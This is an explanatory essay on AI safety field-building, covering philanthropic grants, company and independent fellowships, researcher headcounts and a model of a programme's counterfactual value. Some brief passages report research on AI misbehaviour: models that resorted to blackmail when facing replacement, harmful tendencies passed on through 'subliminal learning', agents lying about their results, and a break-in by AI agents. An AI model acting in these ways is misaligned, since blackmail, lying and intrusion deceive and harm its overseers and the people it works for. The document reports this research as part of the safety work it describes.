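# AI companies, government institutes and the role of philanthropy in AI safety field-building

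## What philanthropic field-building did and who employs safety researchers now

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm, especially by acting in ways their developers did not intend, and how to prevent that harm. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 by subject and found that 72% dealt with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) or alignment training (training a model to behave as intended).

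Field-building has helped both this technical research and work on AI policy and governance to grow. Field-building is work that increases the number, skill or coordination of the people in a field, as opposed to doing the field's research. Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker that has paid for much of it, calls it capacity-building. From about 2015, philanthropic donors paid for most of the recruitment and training that brought people into AI safety. Frontier companies, which train the most capable models and include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now hire and train people for this work too. So do universities and government institutes, the state bodies that test advanced AI or fund research on its safety.

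Field-building means finding people, training them, paying them while they learn, choosing what they study, and founding organisations for them to work in. Marius Hobbhahn's career, which Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving recounts in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, involved all five. In his first week at university in 2015, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. He went on to a master's degree and a doctorate in machine learning with safety work in mind. In 2022 a grant from the donor-financed Long-Term Future Fund let him begin safety research on the side and eased his doubts about whether the move was financially responsible. He paused the doctorate in early 2023 for a fellowship called MATS. There he concluded that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while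 pursuing others, and that nobody was building tests for it. He founded Apollo Research to build them, with starting capital from philanthropists, and he says Apollo would not exist without MATS. Bergal acknowledges that she picked her cases, so they cannot show how often careers go this way. Universities taught Hobbhahn machine learning, while donors mostly paid for his move into safety and for the company of people who had already made it.

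### From the 2015 grants to Coefficient Giving

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit founded the year before, published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". The founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it. Elon Musk committed $10 million, citing the signatories' agreement. On 1 July the institute announced grants totaling about $7 million over up to three years for 37 research teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, according to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Part of the money came from the Open Philanthropy Project, a young grantmaker created by the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, which says it added $1,186,000 to the roughly $6 million the institute had planned to give.

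The winners included the president of the main American association of AI researchers, one of its past presidents, and the president of the field's largest international conference body. They had secure posts and students of their own. The round served two of the five functions by paying them and drawing them towards a new subject. Recruiting and training newcomers in significant numbers came later.

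Open Philanthropy made risks from advanced AI a major priority in 2016. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky wrote that the cause was extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable, the organisation's three criteria. He described the decision as a larger bet than the organisation was placing on any other focus area that year, though not necessarily in money. Neglectedness is the most relevant criterion here, because the cause becomes less neglected with every job that someone else creates in the field. A year later Dewey, the organisation's programme officer for the area, was treating the field's growth as both a strategy and a measure of progress. He wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that this was not certain to be the right strategy, but that it gave the funder something it could track.

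Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its capacity-building team has 11 staff, a third of the organisation's grantmaking capacity on AI, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Bergal, a member of that team, explains the preference for funding people with what she calls the multiplier argument. If a researcher spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to enter the field for life, instead of spending that time on research, the field gains almost a whole career. This holds only if the friend is as talented and if such efforts do change what people work on, and most of her essay is about the second condition.

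When she joined in 2021, she divided her time between technical research grants and capacity-building, and came to think capacity-building was several times as valuable, perhaps ten times. She now thinks the opportunities in technical grantmaking are significantly better than they were, but still thinks capacity-building is badly underrated. Her team's work depends on that view being right, which is a reason to want other evidence.

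### The programmes a newcomer meets

Student groups are often the first step into the field. Before Harvard had a formal AI safety group, seven to ten students met weekly in a dining hall to talk about threats to human survival. The Harvard AI Safety Team formed in the same circle. It ran a reading group and retreats, and its organisers pushed promising members to apply for internships and bootcamps. Gabriel Wu, who later ran the group and now works on alignment at OpenAI, told Bergal that this made him much more likely to attend REMIX, an interpretability bootcamp.

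80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that publishes career guides and offers free one-to-one advice. Its advisers help people weigh options, introduce them to researchers, and sometimes help them find a job or funding. The organization has shifted its main effort to helping people work on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds (80,000 Hours, 2025). Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance. In his second year at university, an 80,000 Hours adviser persuaded him on a call that he could try safety work without first being sure of it, and put him in touch with people who did it.

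BlueDot Impact teaches AI safety through online courses, in which participants read set material and discuss it in small groups with a facilitator. The courses require little technical preparation. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp of about a month in London for people who can already program but need to learn the machine-learning engineering used in safety experiments.

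MATS, which began in 2021, is a fellowship (a paid, fixed-term research placement with a mentor). The autumn 2026 cohort ran for ten weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London. According to MATS (2026), each fellow received a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, or roughly $30,000 in total, plus housing, meals and travel. Mentors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and from independent groups such as Redwood Research, so company employees do a good part of the teaching even in a programme outside the companies. In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year and opened a track for people who want to found organisations or run programmes, which extends its work from training to the last of the five functions.

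Constellation runs a shared workspace in Berkeley where staff of several safety organisations work beside visitors and fellows. It also runs its own fellowship, Astra. The workspace is useful mostly because of the people one meets there, so its value is harder to measure than that of a course. Wu names the chance to visit as one of the things that mattered to him.

Demand for these places has grown fast. In September 2025, Kidd (2025), who directs MATS, reported in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* that applications to the programme were rising by 70% a year, and passed on a figure from BlueDot of 4.7-fold growth a year. Anthropic now offers a way into the field alongside the donor-funded programmes. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a directory, lists a paid residency at the company in its November 2026 edition.

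### Who employs the researchers

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) contains the most detailed public headcount. He estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people working full time worked on AI safety in September 2025, about 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. His estimate for 2022 was 400, of whom 300 did technical work.

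McAleese searched for organisations using Google and an AI research tool, then estimated the size of each one's staff from its staff page, LinkedIn presence and published output. He describes each estimate as an intuitive guess. Curves fitted to the results give growth of 24% a year in the number of technical organisations and 21% a year in their staff. He gives about 30% a year for the non-technical side, but this can only be a rough average because a straight line fits those data well, and linear growth has no constant percentage rate.

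His technical table lists 67 active organisations with 604 full-time equivalents between them. Sorting its rows by type of employer gives this:

| Employer | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies (Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5) | 90 | 15% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 8% |
| Academic research groups | 125 | 21% |
| All others | 339 | 56% |

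The last row includes independent testing organisations such as METR (31) and Apollo Research (19), the interpretability start-up Goodfire (29), and many groups of five people or fewer. It also includes field-building organisations, since McAleese counts the staff of MATS (20) and Constellation (18) as technical safety workers. On the non-technical side, the two companies in the table, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, account for 20 of the 489 people. Three state bodies account for 85: the European AI Office (50), the UK institute (25) and its American counterpart (10).

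Independent bodies were still the largest group in 2025, so on these figures it seems premature to say that companies and governments have taken over as employers. The university or company that employs a researcher also may not be the one funding the work, because academic groups often rely on outside grants, as the 37 teams of 2015 did.

Readers found several faults in the count, though, and the most serious concerns the companies. One was surprised by how few people it listed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another put DeepMind's safety team alone at more than 40. McAleese replied that he had worked from published research agendas, that his figures might be too low for firms growing so quickly, and that he had left out staff who work on safety only some of the time. He agreed with an academic who objected that the method measures employment at organisations that call themselves AI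 safety organisations, and so misses university researchers who do the work under another label. The count is also too high in places. It lists 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member of the centre thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

The early figures, by contrast, are too high, because McAleese assigns each organisation its present size for every year since its foundation. Google DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. The method gives about 50 people for 2015, but a reader who was around at the time remembered at most 30, and McAleese conceded that his number was too high. Inflated early figures understate growth, so the true rate was probably above 21%. The increase from 400 to 1,100 partly reflects a wider search, which covered more organisations and added some people who were already in the field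 at the time of the earlier count. Another reader noticed that past years had always been revised upwards and calculated that the current total might need raising by 50 to 100%.

Newer estimates are higher but less precise. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* says the figure of 1,100 may be an undercount and suggests that a few thousand people now work on major risks from AI. Olson (2026) tallied safety staff at AI companies in a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to a summary of the column, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. Roughly 200 of them were at OpenAI, where McAleese had counted 15.

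Such a wide gap must be partly due to differing definitions. The tally does not define a safety job, and it may include policy staff or people who handle abuse by users. Still, it gives a rough ceiling. If 373 replaces McAleese's 85 for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the rest of his technical table is unchanged, the companies' share rises from 15% to 42%. The actual share for 2026 is probably between the two. Even 15% is very different from the situation in 2015, when a donor who paid someone to work on AI safety was often paying a person whom nobody else would have paid to do it. If companies, governments and universities now employ and train many of these people, what does a donor's money still change?

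## How to calculate whether a training programme still makes a difference

A donor's money is pivotal when it makes a difference that no one else would have made. Testing this means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the money, but only the first can be observed. For example, a fellowship's staff can count how many alumni hold safety jobs, but not how many would have held those jobs anyway.

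Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, says in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that a career grant and a fellowship at the research organisation GovAI made him useful much faster. He also thinks he would probably have entered the field anyway. If he is right, the field gained some extra time from him because of the grant and fellowship, but not an extra person.

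An additional entrant is a person who works in AI safety because of a programme and otherwise would not. Even additional entrants change little if they take posts that equally good people would have filled, and the share of them who do only this is the programme's displacement. A programme can also matter to people who were coming anyway, by changing what they work on. This is its direction effect. A simple model puts these together:

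V = N(p1 − p0)(1 − d) + N·p0·q

V is the programme's value, measured in additional entrants to the field, and N is the number of participants. The share who enter the field with the programme is p1, and the share who would enter without it is p0. Displacement is d. The direction effect, q, is the gain from redirecting each person who would have entered anyway, as a fraction of the value of an additional entrant. If q is 0.1, redirecting ten such people is worth as much as adding one entrant. Each additional entrant counts as 1 whatever they work on, so the model leaves out any direction effect on them.

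The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had a more elaborate model built in 2023. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* also subtracts the expected result without a programme from the result with it, but measures results in years of research, adjusted for the researcher's ability and the topic's relevance to safety. Its simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of a research career lasting 58 years. The programme changes only their research topic, from one with no relevance to safety to adversarial robustness, the study of how models withstand inputs designed to make them fail. The gain is 10 × 0.02 × 58, or 11.6 research years. This could be called entry if the original topic lies outside the field, or direction if the students would have considered it safety work. Anyone using the formula above therefore has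 to define the field's boundaries before counting entrants.

### Three illustrative cases

This example uses invented figures for a programme with 100 participants, a cost of $5 million and a q of 0.1. Before companies run their own programmes, 80 participants enter the field, including 20 who would have entered anyway. Of the 60 additional entrants, a quarter only displace someone else, which leaves 45. The 20 who would have entered anyway add 2 through the direction effect, so V is 47.

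Then companies open residencies and recruit beginners directly, so that 60 of the 100 would get in without the programme. The programme still sends 80 people into safety jobs and its annual report looks the same, but V has fallen to 21.

However, company hiring may also create jobs. If 90 participants now find work in the field and only 5% of the additional entrants displace anyone, V is 34.5.

| Case | p1 | p0 | d | Entry | Direction | V | Cost per additional entrant |
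|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before company programmes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 45 | 2 | 47 | $111,000 |
| After company programmes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 15 | 6 | 21 | $333,000 |
| Company hiring also creates posts | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 28.5 | 6 | 34.5 | $175,000 |

The last column divides the $5 million by the additional entrants who remain after displacement.

p0 matters most in this calculation, but nobody can observe it, and surveys of participants, the usual source for it, are not accurate to ten points. Errors in p0 also matter more as it rises. With d at 0.25, a ten-point error changes V by 6.5, which is tolerable when V is 47 but is almost a third of V when V is 21. An additional entrant costs $222,000 if the true p0 after company programmes is 0.5, and $667,000 if it is 0.7.

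### How much displacement to expect

The right value for d depends on how employers hire. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* applies supply and demand to the question. When one more person looks for work in a field, wages fall very slightly, so employers create posts and some workers leave for other fields. If the same fall in wages leads employers to create D posts and S workers to leave, the newcomer adds D/(D + S) of a job, and d is S/(D + S). If the two responses are equal, the newcomer adds half a job. The d of 0.25 in the first two rows of the table means that employers respond three times as strongly as workers do.

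A newcomer adds nothing to the total number of jobs if a regulator fixes that number, as with training places for British doctors, but adds close to one whole job if employers take anyone above a certain standard and struggle to find such people. Between these extremes, a safety team with a fixed headcount is closer to the first, and one with posts it has been unable to fill is closer to the second.

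80,000 Hours had sometimes oversimplified this idea by telling readers that a person's direct impact in a job is near zero because somebody else would have done it. It apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), worried that it had put people off good jobs. Taking a job can still make a difference because the post might otherwise stay empty or go to a much weaker candidate. It also leaves the runner-up free to work elsewhere, perhaps on the same problem.

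Still, displacement can be severe. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) measured it in 235 French labour markets. The researchers randomly chose what share of young, educated job seekers in each market would get help finding work, from none to all, and then randomly chose the individuals. After eight months, the people assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job. The gains did not last, and they came partly at the expense of eligible people who received no help, especially in weak labour markets and where job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers. The programme seems to have had very little net benefit.

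Junior safety researchers, too, compete mainly with other educated people. The French result also points to a problem with the obvious way to evaluate a fellowship, which is to compare accepted applicants with those it narrowly rejected. If fellows take posts that the rejected applicants would otherwise have got, the fellowship leaves those applicants worse off, and the gap between the two groups overstates what the fellowship added.

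*The Green Book 2026* (2026), the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, sets a stricter default for British civil servants. It tells them to assume that every job a project creates will go to someone who leaves another job, unless they have compelling evidence otherwise and their department's chief economist signs off. This does not mean that d should be 1 for AI safety, because the Treasury is counting jobs in the whole country. A programmer who leaves a bank for a safety institute adds nothing to that total, but a donor who cares about AI safety has gained a researcher. The Treasury's rule that anyone who assumes less displacement must produce the evidence would still suit field-building well.

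### Employers as substitutes and as complements

Another employer substitutes for a training programme when it raises p0 by taking in people the programme would otherwise have had to bring into the field. It complements the programme when it raises p1 or lowers d by giving graduates jobs to move into. The same company can do both. A paid residency for beginners mostly raises p0, while a growing safety team that hires experienced people mostly raises p1 or lowers d.

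Spending on researchers is their number multiplied by their average wage, so if the number of trained people cannot grow, extra spending only raises wages. The economist Paul Romer made this argument about American subsidies for company research in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2001). He doubted that the number would grow by itself, partly because students knew so little about the job market. His research assistant asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering what their graduates earned, and none supplied the distribution of salaries. By Romer's reasoning, a company that doubles its budget for safety research makes training more valuable, provided that a shortage of trained people limits the work.

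In the example, complementarity cannot fully offset the rise in p0. Once p0 is 0.6, even a programme that got every participant into the field and displaced nobody would have a V of 46, below the original 47. It could exceed 46 only by taking more people, finding people with a lower p0, or having a larger effect on what its participants work on.

Economists have asked the same question about research funding, namely whether public money adds to company spending or replaces it. In *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (1999), David, Hall and Toole reviewed 35 years of statistical studies and called the overall findings ambivalent. This leaves no general rule to apply to AI safety, so each employer's effect has to be estimated from evidence about that employer.

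### When most of the value lies in direction

As p0 rises, fewer participants are additional entrants and more are people the programme can only redirect. Direction accounts for 4% of V before company programmes, 29% after them, and 17% if company hiring also creates posts. If p0 equalled p1, direction would account for all of V.

The estimate of q therefore deserves scrutiny. If q is zero, V equals the entry term, which gives 45, 15 and 28.5. A negative q means that participants do less useful work than they would have chosen alone, for example because a fellowship steers them all towards its mentors' favourite subject. If q is −0.1, the values are 43, 9 and 22.5. Bergal accepts that field-building can do harm, for instance by misrepresenting key ideas or empowering people who make the field worse, though she thinks the benefits have probably been much larger.

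*The Green Book 2026* recommends calculating a switching value, the value of a key assumption at which a project stops being worth its cost. A simpler version is the q at which V falls to zero. Before company programmes, that would be −2.25, which is hard to imagine, since at −1 everyone who was coming anyway already loses the equivalent of a whole career's value. After company programmes, it is only −0.25, so a programme that mildly misdirected its participants could now be worthless, even though it would have been well worth having before.

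The effect can be just as large in the other direction, and q can exceed 1. The Center for AI Safety judged research on trojans, hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off in a model, to be ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. On that view, moving one person from robustness to trojans is worth more than recruiting several people to work on robustness. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* acknowledges that a programme's estimated impact could differ a thousandfold between two plausible opinions about which topics matter. Any value for q therefore includes an opinion about which research is worth doing, so people who agree on all the facts about a fellowship may still disagree about its value.

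The formula leaves out speed, which is what Hazell says he gained. The Center's model discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, so bringing a whole career forward by a year is worth a fifth of a career. If the programme did that for the 60 people who would have entered anyway, it would add the equivalent of 12 entrants, nearly as many as the 15 it brings in after company programmes have begun. The gain would be smaller if early research isn't worth that much more than later research.

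### What a donor buys if someone else would have paid

V compares a world with the programme to one without it. A donor also has to ask whether the programme would find another funder without their money. In GiveWell's *The fungibility question*, a donor considers giving $10 million to a vaccination programme that the government would otherwise fund. If the donor pays, the same vaccinations go ahead and the government spends its $10 million on something less important, so the donor has in effect paid for the less important thing. GiveWell calls this funging, from "fungibility".

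The model can include the chance, f, that another funder would have paid. If r is the value of that funder's next-best project as a share of the programme's own value, V, the donor's money achieves V × (1 − f + f·r). GiveWell thought there was a 20% chance that a large malaria funder would replace it in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and a 65% chance in Togo. It estimated that the main such funder's alternative use of the money would be about 14% as valuable as the malaria programme. A grant therefore keeps about 83% of its apparent value in Sokoto and 44% in Togo.

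For a safety fellowship, r depends on who would have funded it if the donor had not. Another safety donor would probably move its money to a similar programme, so little would be lost. A company might spend the money on its products instead. If there is an even chance that a company would have paid for the programme with a V of 21, and nothing it did with the money instead would help safety, the donor's $5 million adds an expected value of 10.5.

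Donors can also draw in other people's resources, which GiveWell calls leverage. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) gives the example of a charity that spends $5,000 on pills, which leads a government to spend $5,000 distributing them. Together they save 1,000 lives, but the government's money would otherwise have saved 250. GiveWell therefore credits the charity with 750 lives for its $5,000, or about $6.67 each, whereas dividing the combined cost by all the lives saved would give $10. Similarly, donors don't pay for the hours that company researchers spend mentoring MATS fellows, but the calculation should subtract the research the mentors would have done in that time.

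All these probabilities are guesses. When a reader asked where the 20% and 65% came from, a GiveWell employee answered that they were necessarily subjective, and that GiveWell had occasionally checked whether programmes it turned down found money elsewhere. Grantmakers in AI safety could run the same check on the fellowships they reject.

GiveWell also admits that its calculation covers only the short term and misses cases where a charity proves that something works and a government later takes it over. If companies opened residencies because they had seen donor-funded fellowships produce good researchers, donors deserve part of the credit for the rise in p0, but that is not a reason to keep funding the same fellowships.

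### The value of the next dollar

Dividing V by the budget gives the average value per dollar. A donor deciding whether to give more needs the value of the next dollar, which can be quite different. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Room for more funding* points out that when returns diminish, past averages overstate what extra money will do.

Suppose that $1 million of the example's $5 million goes on fixed costs, such as an office. Each extra place then costs $40,000, compared with an average of $50,000. Before company programmes existed, if 20 more participants had been as promising as the first 100, each additional entrant would have cost about $89,000, compared with an average of $111,000. But a programme that has already picked its best applicants may find that only half of the next 20 enter the field, and that a fifth of the 20 would have entered anyway. Each additional entrant then costs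 about $178,000.

Company hiring can reverse this, because the applicants a fellowship ranks highest may be the ones a company would hire anyway. Once p0 reaches 0.6, the average participant in the example adds 0.15 of an entrant after displacement. On the same basis, a less polished applicant with a 50% chance of entering through the programme and a 10% chance without it adds 0.3.

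## Safety teams and fellowships at frontier companies

The value of a donor-funded programme depends heavily on p0, the share of its participants who would have entered the field without it. Companies raise p0 when they take on people who are not yet safety researchers. Anthropic began doing this through a fellowship in 2025 and has expanded it several times since.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

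Anthropic designed the programme as a pilot in which 10 to 15 fellows would spend six months on safety research under its staff, starting in March 2025. It mainly sought mid-career technical people who were interested in safety but unsure how to move into it, and wanted each to produce a paper as first or joint first author. In the previous year, its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, from which the company concluded that newcomers could speed up its own safety work. Fellows were not employees, but Anthropic paid them $2,100 a week and budgeted about $10,000 per fellow per month for computing and other research costs. They worked with open-source models and public APIs.

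Anthropic soon changed the format. In August 2025 it offered fellowships of about two months, with a possible extension of four more. For the May and July 2026 cohorts, it settled on four months, with a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. Further cohorts followed for late September 2026 and January 2027. The stipend and computing now total about $127,000 per fellow, compared with $115,000 for the six-month pilot, so monthly spending per fellow has risen by about two thirds.

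When Anthropic advertised the 2026 cohorts, it reported that over 80% of the first cohort produced papers and over 40% later joined the company full-time. If the pilot was as small as planned, that 40% is five to seven people. Anthropic has since replaced these figures on its site with totals for the whole programme. It now counts more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and says that over 65% have published work from their fellowship and over 35% of those in past cohorts joined the company to work full-time on safety.

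Recent fellows have had less time to publish, so their lower publication rate doesn't mean that later cohorts were weaker. The hiring rate is harder to interpret because Anthropic has used two measures. In its January 2026 advert, the 40% was the share of fellows who received a job offer, which is a weaker claim than saying that 40% accepted one. By April, Anthropic was reporting that 25–50% received offers, presumably because the rate varied between cohorts.

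Anthropic does not publish cohort sizes, but it has advertised four start dates between the pilot and the end of September 2026, which would make the later cohorts about 45 people each. Larkin repeats an estimate that the programme accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants. If they all applied for the same round, it would have 32 places or a few more, so the two figures are roughly compatible.

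Based on these numbers, roughly 50 to 70 former fellows have taken safety jobs at Anthropic. McAleese's September 2025 count listed only 40 safety researchers in the whole firm, though several readers thought its figures for companies were too low. The fellowship has evidently become one of the main ways into Anthropic's safety teams.

Some of the fellows' research is useful to any developer, not just their host. One project studied "subliminal learning". A "teacher" model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only when the two models shared a base model. Another project put 16 models from several companies in simulated offices, where some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement.

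### From safety research to research talent

At first the programme took only safety researchers. Anthropic began to widen it with a separate advert, also due to close on 12 January 2026, for security fellows to help defend code and infrastructure with AI. By April there were five tracks: safety, security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding outputs that score well), and economics and societal impacts. The programme's stated purpose also changed, from accelerating safety research and fostering research talent in January to fostering "AI research and engineering talent" in April, with no mention of safety.

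Some of the new work makes models more capable. Anthropic's list of possible projects for reinforcement learning fellows includes building training environments that improve its model, Claude, in the fellow's own area of expertise, as well as environments for safety-related tasks. The company asks applicants which track they prefer but by default considers them for all five, so a person who applies out of concern about AI risk could receive an offer to work on something else. Anthropic says it is working to separate applications for capabilities projects from those for safety and security.

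A company fellowship may therefore not be a simple substitute for a donor-funded one. If Anthropic's safety track would have taken a MATS fellow anyway, MATS added little by recruiting that person. If the alternative was the reinforcement learning track, MATS may have kept someone in safety research who would otherwise have left it. Anthropic's safety track raises p0, but its reinforcement learning track can lower it.

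Anthropic has also begun to recruit people well into their careers. Its Residency, which closed to applications on 22 November 2026, is for professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into work on making AI safe and beneficial. Applicants need no background in machine learning. Anthropic argues that skill in framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing matters more as models improve, and that senior people in other fields often have it already. It has advertised a second role, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, which is only partly safety work, for philosophers, economists, lawyers and other experts who would evaluate, improve and apply Claude's capabilities in their fields.

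Converted to monthly amounts, the pay compares with that of the independent programmes as follows:

| Scheme | Length | Pay per month |
|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship | 10 to 12 weeks | $5,000–$5,400 |
| Astra, at Constellation | five months | $8,400 |
| MATS Residency | 6 to 24 months | $13,000–$24,000 |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | four months | $16,700 |
| Anthropic conceptual reasoning fellowship | four months | $25,000–$42,000 |
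| Anthropic Residency | six weeks to six months | $29,000–$42,000 |

Larkin lists the MATS fellowship as a 12-week programme that pays $1,250 a week, though it ran for ten weeks in autumn 2026. Fellows also get housing and meals, which brings the package a little closer to company pay. The MATS Residency comes closest, but it takes at most 30 people a year. Larkin describes it as a salaried post for people pursuing their own long-term agenda. Anyone accepted to both the MATS and Anthropic fellowships has a strong financial reason to choose Anthropic's.

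### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April as a pilot for external researchers. The programme runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Its priority areas include safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, privacy-preserving safety methods, oversight of AI agents, and severe misuse. Fellows come from social science, cybersecurity and human-computer interaction as well as computer science. Each must produce a substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, by the end of the programme.

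OpenAI's fellows receive a stipend, a mentor and credits for using the company's models through its public interface, but no access to internal systems. They can therefore test released models but cannot inspect OpenAI's training runs or internal monitoring. Fellows may work remotely or at Constellation, a Berkeley nonprofit that also houses many of Anthropic's fellows. Constellation handles enquiries about the OpenAI programme and runs applications and interviews for Anthropic's, although the two companies compete for researchers.

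Google DeepMind lends staff to programmes that others run. For example, Victoria Krakovna of its safety team mentors MATS fellows in London on deceptive alignment and on controlling models that may be untrustworthy. Possible projects in MATS's *Google DeepMind* include finding out why agents lie about their results and studying what happens to a model that has a secret during training.

Google DeepMind also helps pay for outside research. Its *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announces up to $10 million for researchers worldwide who study the risks of many AI systems interacting. The other partners are Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation, both philanthropic bodies, and ARIA, a British state research agency, with support from Google's charitable arm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* argues that market forces will deal with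 some of these problems but not others. Companies have good reason to stop their own agents from misbehaving, but less reason to study how those agents interact with everyone else's. OpenAI has also given money to the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK AI Security Institute.

### The teams OpenAI closed

A donor who withdraws because companies have stepped in is relying on them to stay. OpenAI's record is the main reason to doubt that they will. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in mid-2023 with a pledge of 20% of its computing power over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team when the team's head, Miles Brundage,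 left. It disbanded a third team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months.

OpenAI announced the Safety Fellowship two months later, a few hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation of these closures. The journalists, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, also reported that OpenAI had dropped safety from the most significant activities listed in its American tax filings. When they asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative asked what they meant and said it was not "a thing". OpenAI is very unlikely to have organised the fellowship in a few hours, but it knew about the investigation and could choose when to announce the fellowship.

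The Next Web is right that the fellowship has outsiders work on safety independently and does not rebuild anything inside the company. OpenAI still had about 200 full-time safety staff in March 2026, a month after Mission Alignment ended, according to the Bloomberg tally, so closing teams did not mean eliminating safety staff. But the Superalignment team had its own leaders and a promised share of computing power, and credits for a public API do not replace those.

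In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak says he was fired for how he communicated with METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents, although talking to METR was part of his work. The three fear that the way OpenAI spoke about their dismissal has made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

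The public facts do not establish which account is right. Any employer can dismiss people for mishandling confidential material, but a company also has commercial secrets, so there is more that its safety researchers can get into trouble for sharing.

In the earlier example, a programme's V (its value in additional entrants) fell from 47 to 21 after companies began recruiting beginners. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the companies stop and the original conditions return. The expected V is then 0.8 × 21 + 0.2 × 47, or about 26, a quarter more than if company recruitment were certain to last. This assumes the programme is still running when the companies stop. A programme that had closed would have to find staff and mentors again, so there is some value in keeping it open even through years when companies do most of the recruiting.

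### Why a company trains people who may leave

About 65% of Anthropic's past fellows did not join the company, and those who did can leave. The economist Gary Becker explained in *Human Capital* (1964) why a company might hesitate to pay for training people who may work elsewhere. He distinguished general skills, which are useful to many employers, from specific skills, which are useful only to the employer that teaches them. If training makes a worker worth $50,000 a year more to every company in an industry, and the companies compete freely for staff, the worker's pay also rises by $50,000, because a rival would outbid any employer who offered less. The company that provided the training gets nothing back, so it will not pay for it, and the worker must bear the cost, usually by accepting low wages while learning. Rivals have no reason to bid for specific skills, so the employer can keep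 some of the gain from teaching them and will pay some of the cost.

Company fellowships do not fit this well. Anthropic's fellows mostly use open-source models and public interfaces, and OpenAI's fellows have no access to its internal systems, so most of what they learn would be just as useful at another company or at METR. Anthropic's fellows also receive $3,850 a week, or about $200,000 a year, so they do not appear to be paying for their training through low wages.

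Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke tackled the same puzzle in Germany, where companies bore part of the cost of teaching apprentices skills they could take elsewhere. In *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* (1999), they showed that companies will pay if training raises productivity by more than it raises wages. Let τ be the amount of training, f(τ) the value of what the worker then produces in a year, and w(τ) the worker's wage. The company keeps f(τ) − w(τ). In Becker's competitive market this gap is zero however much training the worker receives. In real markets workers find it costly to change jobs, and the gap may widen with training:

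f′(τ) > w′(τ)

The company then profits from teaching even fully general skills, and keeps adding training until the extra profit no longer covers the extra cost.

One reason for the gap is that a company learns which of its workers are good by watching them for months, which its rivals cannot do, as Acemoglu and Pischke argued in *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998). Outsiders see only that someone is looking for a job and may suspect that the current employer was happy to lose them. They offer less than a good worker is worth, so the company can keep its best people for less than their full value. The German data supported this explanation over one based on skills that are useful only at one company. But in the same model, if people often change jobs for ordinary reasons, employers stop being suspicious of those who leave and bid more for them, so companies have less reason to train anyone.

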